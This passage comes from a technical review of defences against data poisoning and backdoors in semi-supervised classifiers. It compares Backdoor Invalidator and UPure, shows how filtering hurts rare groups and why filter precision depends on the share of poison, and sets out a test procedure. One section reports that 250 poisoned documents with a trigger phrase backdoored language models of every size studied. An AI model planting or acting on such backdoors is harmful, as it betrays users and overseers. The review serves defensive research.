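| Exclusion labels | 86.4 / 1.2 | 53.1 / 0.2 |
| Mixing | 93.9 / 26.7 | 70.4 / 53.8 |
| Blur and mixing | 93.1 / 5.7 | 65.9 / 12.4 |
| Blur and exclusion labels | 84.1 / 0.4 | 51.3 / 0.3 |
| All three | 93.4 / 2.5 | 65.4 / 3.2 |

Exclusion labels give the strongest protection but reduce accuracy the most. Mixing recovers most of the lost accuracy but slightly raises the attack success rate.

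The paper's table shows that the defence lowered accuracy by 5.7 points on CIFAR-100, although the abstract claims that it does not sacrifice accuracy. The main text does acknowledge that accuracy sometimes suffers. The loss appears to be larger with few labels. With 40 labels on CIFAR-10, the defended classifier reached 78.1%, while Sohn and colleagues got 88.6% from undefended FixMatch in a different setup. Wang and colleagues explain that the defence relies heavily on labelled images to teach the model the real features of each class. It also assumes that the labelled set contains no poisoned images.

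The defence remained fairly effective when the attacker poisoned more images. On CIFAR-10, attack success was 7.6% when half of the target class was poisoned. On CIFAR-100, it reached 21.3% when every image of the target class carried the trigger.

Starting from a pretrained network may offer some protection. Wang and colleagues found that a network pretrained on clean ImageNet images was much less vulnerable than one trained from scratch, especially in the first 100,000 steps. This fits the slope calculation, because the trigger helps a model less if it already recognises deer. But Connor and Emanuele report that their attack with moderately changed images was also highly effective on pretrained networks, and pretraining made Carlini's path attack easier.

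### UPure

UPure, short for unlabelled data purification, appeared at the Winter Conference on Applications of Computer Vision (WACV) in 2025. It changes the images in the pool once, before training, and leaves the training method alone:

1. Convert each image with the discrete cosine transform, which describes it as a sum of wave patterns from broad to fine. A 32 × 32 image gives a 32 × 32 table of strengths for each colour.
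2. Add random noise to the 16 × 16 corner of the table that holds the finest patterns in both directions.
3. Convert the table back into an image and blank out a random patch.

The defence needs no labels or clean reference images. Lee and colleagues also tried setting the corner to zero, which left an attack success rate of 0.7%, and replacing it with the fine patterns of a labelled image, which reduced accuracy more.

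The highlighted fall in attack success from 99.78% to 0% comes from a single setting, FlexMatch on STL-10, but attack success fell below 2% in 17 of 18 combinations of dataset and method. The exception was ReMixMatch on CIFAR-10, where it fell from 83.7% to 29.6%. The following table compares UPure with Backdoor Invalidator, using FixMatch and the same type of trigger. Each cell gives clean accuracy and then attack success rate, in per cent.

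| Dataset | No defence (Wang) | Backdoor Invalidator | No defence (Lee) | UPure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 94.2 / 93.8 | 93.4 / 2.5 | 92.8 / 97.5 | 91.1 / 0.0 |
| SVHN | 94.5 / 97.1 | 95.1 / 0.5 | 97.6 / 98.8 | 96.5 / 0.0 |
| STL-10 | 91.8 / 92.4 | 92.3 / 1.2 | 91.8 / 99.6 | 91.2 / 0.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | 71.1 / 91.8 | 65.4 / 3.2 | 70.4 / 99.2 | 71.0 / 0.0 |

UPure looks better on CIFAR-100 and achieved its CIFAR-10 result with 100 labels, compared with 4,000 for Backdoor Invalidator. But neither team tested the other's defence, so the comparison is indirect.

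UPure also lowers accuracy somewhat when there is no attack. On clean CIFAR-10 data, FixMatch reached 88.0% with UPure, and ReMixMatch only 77.8%. Without any defence, the two methods reached 91.1% and 91.3% in tests by Shejwalkar and colleagues that used the same number of labels. FlexMatch lost almost no accuracy with UPure.

It is unclear why UPure works so well. Lee and colleagues report a peak signal-to-noise ratio of 45.4 decibels for the altered images, or a typical change of about 1.4 on a brightness scale from 0 to 255. The trigger changes pixels by much more than that, so the noise can hardly hide it. Their theorem on how often the trigger fails doesn't resolve this, because it counts how many strengths in the table change, not how much they change. An independent replication would be valuable, particularly since erasing the fine patterns altogether worked slightly less well than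 adding weak noise to them.

Blurring produced conflicting results too. When Lee and colleagues blurred only the pool, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell by 28 points. Wang and colleagues lost 1.6 points from blurring, but they also blurred the labelled images and had forty times as many labels. A builder who blurs the pool should probably blur the labelled images too, so that the two sets don't differ in sharpness.

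### Triggers that are not fine and repetitive

Both defences rely on the trigger resembling fine, repeating noise. A blur removes a pattern that changes from one pixel to the next but hardly affects one that changes gradually across the image. UPure alters only a quarter of the wave patterns, and the broad ones are not among them. Extending either defence to broader patterns would destroy more of the information the classifier needs. When Lee and colleagues enlarged the corner from 16 × 16 to 24 × 24, accuracy fell by up to 2.3 points, even though the larger corner still excluded the broadest patterns.

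The assumption has some support. Shejwalkar and colleagues found that heavy alteration defeated triggers without repetition. Wang and colleagues therefore argue that relying on these findings doesn't make their defence less general, and they note that the defence also lowered the success of three conventional attacks. But those attacks barely worked even without the defence, so they are a weak test.

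Connor and Emanuele's results are stronger evidence against the assumption. Their trigger was a few conspicuous marks that did not cover the image, yet their attack succeeded against FixMatch more than 90% of the time. They used five times as much poison as Shejwalkar and colleagues and also made the images harder to recognise, which may explain why their attack worked. Neither Backdoor Invalidator nor UPure has been tested against this attack. Lee and colleagues tested a second, invisible trigger, and UPure reduced its success from 91.2% to 0%, but that trigger was also repetitive.

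Backdoor Invalidator depends less on the assumption than UPure does, because only its blur targets fine patterns. Its exclusion labels and mixing could in principle weaken any trigger, and exclusion labels alone reduced attack success to 1.2% on CIFAR-10. Wang and colleagues report no results for exclusion labels and mixing without the blur, which would be the most informative version to test because it is roughly the defence that remains when a trigger survives blurring.

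Neither paper includes an adaptive attack. Both use previously published attacks designed to survive the alterations made in ordinary training, not these defences. An attacker who knows which patterns UPure alters can look for a trigger among the patterns it leaves unchanged. Against Backdoor Invalidator, the attacker would also have to overcome exclusion labels and mixing, which is probably harder, but that protection lowers the classifier's accuracy, especially with few labels.

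## What filtering does to the classifier, and how to test a filter

Every filter removes some clean examples, which can lower accuracy on particular classes while barely changing the average. Semi-supervised training already helps some classes much more than others, so a builder needs to know how much accuracy differs between classes without the filter before attributing any differences to it.

### Which classes gain from the unlabelled pool

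Zhu, Luo and Liu (2021), in *The Rich Get Richer*, measured how much different classes and groups gain from the pool. They compare the semi-supervised classifier with one trained only on the labelled set and with an ideal one trained on the whole dataset with true labels. For each group,

benefit ratio = (semi-supervised accuracy − labelled-only accuracy) / (ideal accuracy − labelled-only accuracy).

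At a ratio of 1, the pool is as useful as a full set of labels. A negative ratio means accuracy on the group would have been higher without the pool. If accuracy on cars rises from 80% to 92% and the ideal is 95%, the ratio is 12/15, or 0.8. If accuracy on dogs falls from 50% to 48% and the ideal is 90%, the ratio is −2/40, or −0.05.

With 25 labels per class on CIFAR-10, MixMatch kept improving on cars, which it recognised well from the start, while accuracy on dogs stayed low. When five classes, including dogs, had only 12 labels each, accuracy on dogs fell during training. Groups within a class can also lose accuracy. On CIFAR-100, the team trained on 20 broad classes and measured accuracy on the 100 narrow classes within them, some of which had negative ratios.

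The cause is confirmation bias, which is worst for classes that the model recognises badly after learning the labelled set. Zhu and colleagues prove a bound for a simple procedure that trains on the labelled set, labels the pool once, and then trains on everything. With probability at least 1 − δ, the final error is at most

η × (*N*ᵤ/*N*) + *s* + √(2 log(4/δ) / *N*).

Here η is the error of the first model, *N*ᵤ/*N* is the pool's share of the data, and *s* measures how undecided the pseudo-labels are, with *s* equal to zero if every example gets a single class. With a large pool, the bound is not far above 5% for a group that starts with an error of 5%, and near 40% for one that starts at 40%. Methods that keep updating their pseudo-labels may do better than this.

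The next table summarises their results on Jigsaw Toxicity, a set of online comments labelled toxic or non-toxic. The eight groups are toxic and non-toxic comments that mention Asian, black, Latin or white people.

| Setting | Lowest benefit ratio | Highest benefit ratio | Groups that lost accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 labels, unbalanced | −13.8% | 29.5% | 3 |
| 400 labels, labelled set balanced | −11.3% | 33.9% | 2 |
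| 400 labels, labelled set and pool balanced | −7.4% | 40.6% | 1 |
| 800 labels, labelled set and pool balanced | 3.9% | 25.0% | 0 |

Balancing the groups and adding labels seem to help, but the individual ratios are noisy. For example, the ratio for toxic comments that mention white people went from −9.6% to 33.9% when only the labelled set was balanced. A builder also can't compute the ideal accuracy without labelling the whole pool, but can still see which groups the pool harms by comparing the semi-supervised classifier with the labelled-only one, group by group.

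According to *Avoiding Structural Failure Modes in Tabular Fair SSL* (2026), adding a fairness penalty to the loss pushes predictions towards the class boundaries, so fewer pseudo-labels pass the confidence threshold and the model may almost stop learning from the unlabelled pool.

### Average accuracy after removal

Removing wrong labels helps a great deal when there are many of them. In *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) computed each example's gradient and kept only the pattern of which weights it would change most. They flagged an example if the pattern fit better after they replaced the example's label with the most similar other class. They then retrained without the flagged examples in 22 settings, with about 5% to 60% of the labels wrong.

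Accuracy rose in all 22 settings, by 11.6 points on average and by up to 47. Removing the same number of random examples changed accuracy by less than two points, so the gain came from which examples were removed, not from the smaller dataset. With clean labels, retraining after the filter changed accuracy by at most 0.13 points. All of this was supervised training on thousands of labels, so the gains are weak evidence for what would happen with a labelled set of 40.

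Filtering has less room to help when few labels are wrong. *Identifying Suspected Mislabeled Apps in Google Play Application Removal Prediction* (2026) applied three detectors to 870,514 apps, and all three flagged the same 7,598, or 0.9% of the data. No form of removal improved the classifier, and neither did reversing the suspect labels. The largest change lowered AUC (the same measure as AUROC) by 0.0055, from about 0.79. The removed apps also carried useful information, and larger removals did more harm. The test set contained wrong labels too, which may have hidden part of any benefit.

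Removing clean examples does little harm if similar ones remain, as with the near-duplicates that Carlini's training-dynamics filter nearly flagged. He suggests collecting a few per cent more unlabelled data than necessary to make up for removals, but extra ordinary data won't replace a rare example.

Filters can remove much more clean data when it overlaps with the poison. *SEEP* (2024), a defence for text classifiers, removed at most a quarter of the training data in each test. It removed the most clean examples in attacks where poisoned and clean examples were mixed together in the embeddings.

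### Rare but valid examples

Filters that look for unusual examples tend to remove small groups, which may be groups of people. *FairOD* (2020) shows that a minority group's outlier scores rise as the group gets smaller relative to the majority. The lost value 2.0 in the density example is the same problem.

A filter designed to protect privacy had a similar effect in *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (2026). The test used coloured digits in two classes, even and odd. When 75% of the even digits are red and 75% of the odd ones are blue, blue even digits and red odd digits are minorities in their classes. The filter removed minority digits more often, and accuracy fell more on them than on the rest.

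The reason probably applies to other filters. The classifier can learn a typical red even digit from thousands of others, but has to memorise more about an unusual one. In the same paper, a measure of how much the trained model reveals about one planted example was 1.145 for an example from a minority and 0.043 for one from a majority. Any filter that looks for examples with a large individual effect on the model will therefore tend to pick out minority examples. EPIC, which removes examples with isolated gradients, probably has this weakness.

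Removing data doesn't always harm the smallest groups. On three image datasets, *RCAP* (2026), a method that trains on less data to save time, achieved higher accuracy on the worst-performing group than training on all the data did, even after discarding 90% of it. It mostly discarded examples from large groups, which made the data more balanced. Some competing methods that choose the examples once, before training, failed completely on the worst group of ImageNet, which has a thousand classes.

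Some of the unusual examples in a small group may also be mistakes. In *Outlier-Aware Training for Improving Group Accuracy Disparities* (2022), removing outliers from the examples that an initial model got wrong improved accuracy on the worst group of MultiNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs. The removed examples included annotation errors, which may explain part of the improvement.

A filter's overall false alarm rate can't reveal this kind of damage. Suppose a filter flags 500 of 50,000 clean images, and 60 of them belong to a group of only 100. The overall rate is 1%, but the small group has lost 60% of its images and everyone else 0.9%. *Picket* (2020) uses a measure that exposes the difference:

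γ(*G*) = clean examples of group *G* that the filter keeps / all clean examples of group *G*.

In this example, γ is 0.40 for the small group and 0.991 for the rest, a difference of 0.59. For *Picket*'s filter, the difference between minority and majority groups was below 0.05 for most attributes tested in two demographic datasets.

### Calibration and the decision boundary

A literature search in October 2026 found no study that directly measured how removing examples affects calibration or the decision boundary. Both could plausibly get worse. Filters often remove ambiguous examples, and a model trained only on clear ones may become overconfident. The closest evidence is that Jiang and colleagues improved accuracy near class boundaries by training on rejected images with corrected labels.

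Removing even one example can move the boundary between classes. Suppose a classifier places the boundary halfway between the closest members of two classes. If 2.0 in the density example belongs to the lower group, the boundary lies at 3.5. Without 2.0, it lies at 2.7, and a new input of 3.0 moves from the lower class to the upper one. Deep networks place their boundaries in more complex ways, but they also depend most on unusual examples where data are sparse.

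Builders can measure calibration themselves. They group the test predictions by confidence and compute

calibration error = Σ (*n*ᵦ/*n*) × |accuracyᵦ − average confidenceᵦ|,

where *n*ᵦ is the number of predictions in group *b* and *n* is the total. If half the predictions have a confidence of 0.95 and an accuracy of 0.90, and the other half have 0.70 and 0.60, the error is 0.075. For the boundary, they can track accuracy on test images that lie about equally far from two class averages, using the same embeddings before and after filtering.

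### Why most flagged examples are clean

Suppose a pool of 50,000 examples contains 50 poisoned ones, and a filter catches 95% of the poisoned examples but wrongly flags 1% of the clean ones. It removes about 47 poisoned examples and leaves two or three. It also removes about 500 clean examples, so only about 9% of what it removes is poisoned.

*The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) gives the general rule in terms of odds:

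poisoned : clean among flagged examples = (share of poison caught / share of clean flagged) × (poisoned / clean in the pool).

Here the first factor is 95 and the second is about 0.001, so their product is about 0.095, or one poisoned example for every ten or eleven clean ones. The table shows the same filter applied to pools of 50,000 examples with different amounts of poison.

| Poisoned in pool | Poisoned removed | Clean removed | Precision | Poisoned left |
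|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 500 | 0% | 0 |
| 50 | 47.5 | 499.5 | 9% | 2.5 |
| 500 | 475 | 495 | 49% | 25 |
| 2,500 | 2,375 | 475 | 83% | 125 |

Precision is highest in the last row, even though the most poison gets through there. *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) points out that AUROC doesn't depend on how common the bad examples are, so AUROC would be the same for every pool that contains poison.

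Published precision therefore applies only to pools with a similar share of poison. *Temporal Poisoning* (2026), which tests filters on a type of network that processes timed signals, kept all 592 poisoned examples but only 3,000 clean ones. This raised the share of poison from 10% in the attack to about 16.5% in the test. Our hypothetical filter would have a precision of 95% in that test and 9% in the pool with 50 poisoned examples. The larger share also directly affects the spectral signatures method, because the number of examples the method removes depends on the assumed share of poison.

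### Why the remaining poison matters more

An attack depends on the poison that is still there when the classifier trains. Two or three images are probably too few for most backdoors, and a path attack with only two or three of its 50 images left would have large gaps. But the same filter would leave 50 images if the attacker planted 1,000. If an attack needs *m* examples to work and the attacker plants *M*, the filter has to catch more than

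1 − *m*/*M*

of them. For *m* = 50, this is 50% when *M* is 100 and 95% when *M* is 1,000.

Like DBSCAN, other filters have caught a high share of the poison but left enough for the attack to work. In *Clustering Unsupervised Representations as Defense against Poisoning Attacks* (2026), a filter for a speech classifier removed 99% of the poison and left 54 examples. A few dozen poisoned examples were enough to raise the attack success rate steeply, while clean accuracy stayed near 94.7%. *TraceGuard* (2026), a filter for models that combine images and text, reduced attack success to at most 10% in 17 of 19 tests. In another test, it caught a high share of the poison, but attack success rose from 93.1% to 94.0%.

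Which poisoned examples remain after filtering also matters. Yang and colleagues found that 8% of the poisoned images were enough for some attacks, so a filter that catches 90% could still miss that 8%.

To test a filter, the builder has to retrain the classifier from scratch on the filtered data and attack it again. In *IBD-PSC* (2024), the filter caught all the poisoned samples with almost no false alarms, and attack success after retraining was below 0.5% for the three attacks tested.

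### Poison count and poison share

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested whether a larger dataset dilutes a fixed amount of poison. They trained language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, giving larger models more text. Each poisoned document contained a trigger phrase followed by gibberish, to teach the model to produce gibberish after the trigger.

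With 250 poisoned documents, the attack worked on every model size, although the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The poison made up 0.0035% of the text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. With 100 poisoned documents, the attack failed. In fine-tuning, too, increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on attack success when the number of poisoned examples stayed the same.

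The results undermine any rule that treats poison below a certain percentage as harmless, but they do not show that removing a fixed percentage of the highest-scoring examples fails. If 50 poisoned images have the highest scores, removing the top 1% catches all of them in a pool of 50,000 and in a pool of 5 million. But the number of clean images removed grows from 450 to 49,950, and precision falls from 10% to 0.1%. A builder with a large pool may therefore prefer to remove a smaller percentage, which is safe only if the poison does score highest.

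It is uncertain whether a near-constant number of poisoned examples would also be enough in semi-supervised classifiers, because the language models trained on the attacker's complete text, whereas a classifier has to guess the labels of planted images. Carlini's results don't fit a single number for all datasets. Poisoning 250 images in CIFAR-10 (0.5%) succeeded in all 24 attempts, but poisoning about 600 of the roughly 600,000 images in SVHN (0.1%) succeeded in only 16 of 24. The datasets differ in other ways, so this comparison can't separate the effect of the number of poisoned images from that of their share of the dataset. An experiment could separate the two by keeping the number of poisoned images fixed while enlarging the pool.

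Souly and colleagues tested only a few simple backdoors and did not check whether they survive the full safety training that language models usually receive. More training on clean data gradually weakened one of the backdoors.

### What the published tests leave out

*SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences from 2018 to 2025, nearly all from nine leading AI and security conferences. Only about 58% of the defences were tested against an adaptive attack. About 73% of the papers used MNIST or CIFAR-10, while about 20% used the full ImageNet. Only about 5% reported running time. Fewer than 5% of the defences operated only on the data before training, so there is especially little evidence on filters of this kind.

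The team also ran about 2,800 successful experiments with 15 or 16 defences (the paper gives both numbers), five attacks, four networks and three datasets. The table shows some average results on CIFAR-100. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then attack success rate, in per cent. Metasift and incompatibility clustering work on the data before training, and AIBD works on the finished model.

| Defence | No poison | 0.5% poison | 1% | 5% | 20% |
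|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral signatures | 69.1 / 0.6 | 53.6 / 41.4 | 57.9 / 63.5 | 55.0 / 79.6 | 46.5 / 95.3 |
| Incompatibility clustering | 69.2 / 0.6 | 69.2 / 55.9 | 68.5 / 65.7 | 66.7 / 80.0 | 63.9 / 95.1 |
| Metasift | 12.6 / 0.4 | 12.6 / 8.3 | 12.3 / 22.7 | 12.2 / 47.5 | 9.1 / 68.3 |
| NAD | 68.3 / 0.6 | 65.1 / 32.0 | 64.5 / 33.2 | 61.8 / 20.5 | 62.1 / 25.0 |
| AIBD | 3.6 / 0.0 | 3.5 / 0.0 | 2.9 / 0.1 | 2.8 / 17.4 | 3.1 / 23.1 |

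AIBD reduces attack success to zero at 0.5% poison, but its classifier gets more than 96% of clean images wrong, even without an attack. The classifier trained with incompatibility clustering has good accuracy, but its backdoor still works.

Metasift did badly here, but on ImageNet it was the only defence that worked well, keeping attack success at or below 1% and accuracy between about 66% and 80%. A defence's results on one dataset are therefore a poor guide to its results on another. The team ran every defence with its default settings and acknowledges that tuning would probably have improved several of them.

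They also repeated one experiment ten times. Clean accuracy was stable for most defences, but for more than half of them, attack success varied so widely that a single run could make the defence look either effective or useless.

### A test procedure

A builder usually doesn't know the attacker's trigger or target, so the practical test is to plant known poison in a copy of the pool. This measures how well the filter handles that kind of attack, but it can't prove that the real pool is clean.

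1. Set aside a trusted test set with checked labels, and record the class and any important group of each example. Remove copies of test images from the pool. For a group with an accuracy of 80%, 100 test images give a margin of error of about 8 points either way, and 1,000 give about 2.5.
2. Make several versions of the pool with different amounts of poison, including none. Record the number of planted examples as well as their share. If the real pool has classes of unequal size, the copies should too. *RPP* (2026) does this by making the training data unbalanced and leaving the test set unchanged.
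3. Run the filter on each version and retrain from scratch. For comparison, train on the unfiltered pool and on a pool with the same number of examples removed at random. Because the poison is known, it is also possible to remove exactly the planted examples, which shows how well a perfect filter would do.
4. Repeat everything with several random seeds, changing the planted examples as well as the network's starting weights. Report the spread along with the average.
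5. Attack each retrained classifier and measure clean accuracy, accuracy by group, calibration error and attack success rate. Record the running time as well.
6. Design an adaptive attack. Someone who knows the filter, preferably not the person who built it, should try to get poison past it without making the attack ineffective.
7. Look at what the filter removed. Sort the examples, or a random sample if there are too many, into poison, duplicates, examples of other classes, and rare but valid ones. Compute γ for each group.

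Comparing a filter with random removal helps to explain a loss of accuracy. If filtering lowers accuracy by three points and random removal doesn't lower it, the filter is removing examples that the classifier needs. Random removal also removes a few poisoned examples, so the filter should reduce attack success by clearly more than random removal does.

Runs without poison show whether a filter removes clean examples. *SCR* (2026), which first looks for suspicious classes, caught at least 98% of the poison in every test and removed nothing from three clean datasets. It would need pseudo-labels to screen an unlabelled pool this way. In *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection* (2026), the number of clean CIFAR-10 images flagged varied between seeds, and the paper doesn't explain why. If tested with only one seed, such a filter could appear to have no false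 alarms.

Testing a filter against targeted poisoning takes more training runs than testing it against a backdoor. If all eight attempts at targeted poisoning fail, the attack's true success rate could still be as high as 31%, at 95% confidence. With 30 failed attempts, the upper limit falls to about 10%. A FixMatch run on CIFAR-10 takes 20 hours on a GPU, so 30 attempts take 600 GPU hours.

Shorter training saves time, but it can make a filter look better than it is because it may also weaken the attack, as it probably did in Carlini's shortened runs. Comparing fewer filters with full training runs is safer, and filters that remove too many rare examples can be ruled out before retraining.

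If the last step finds many valid examples from one small group, the builder can restore them after review or give them less weight instead of deleting them. Restoring the whole group without review is risky, because an attacker could hide poison among rare examples. After either change, the builder has to retrain the classifier and attack it again.
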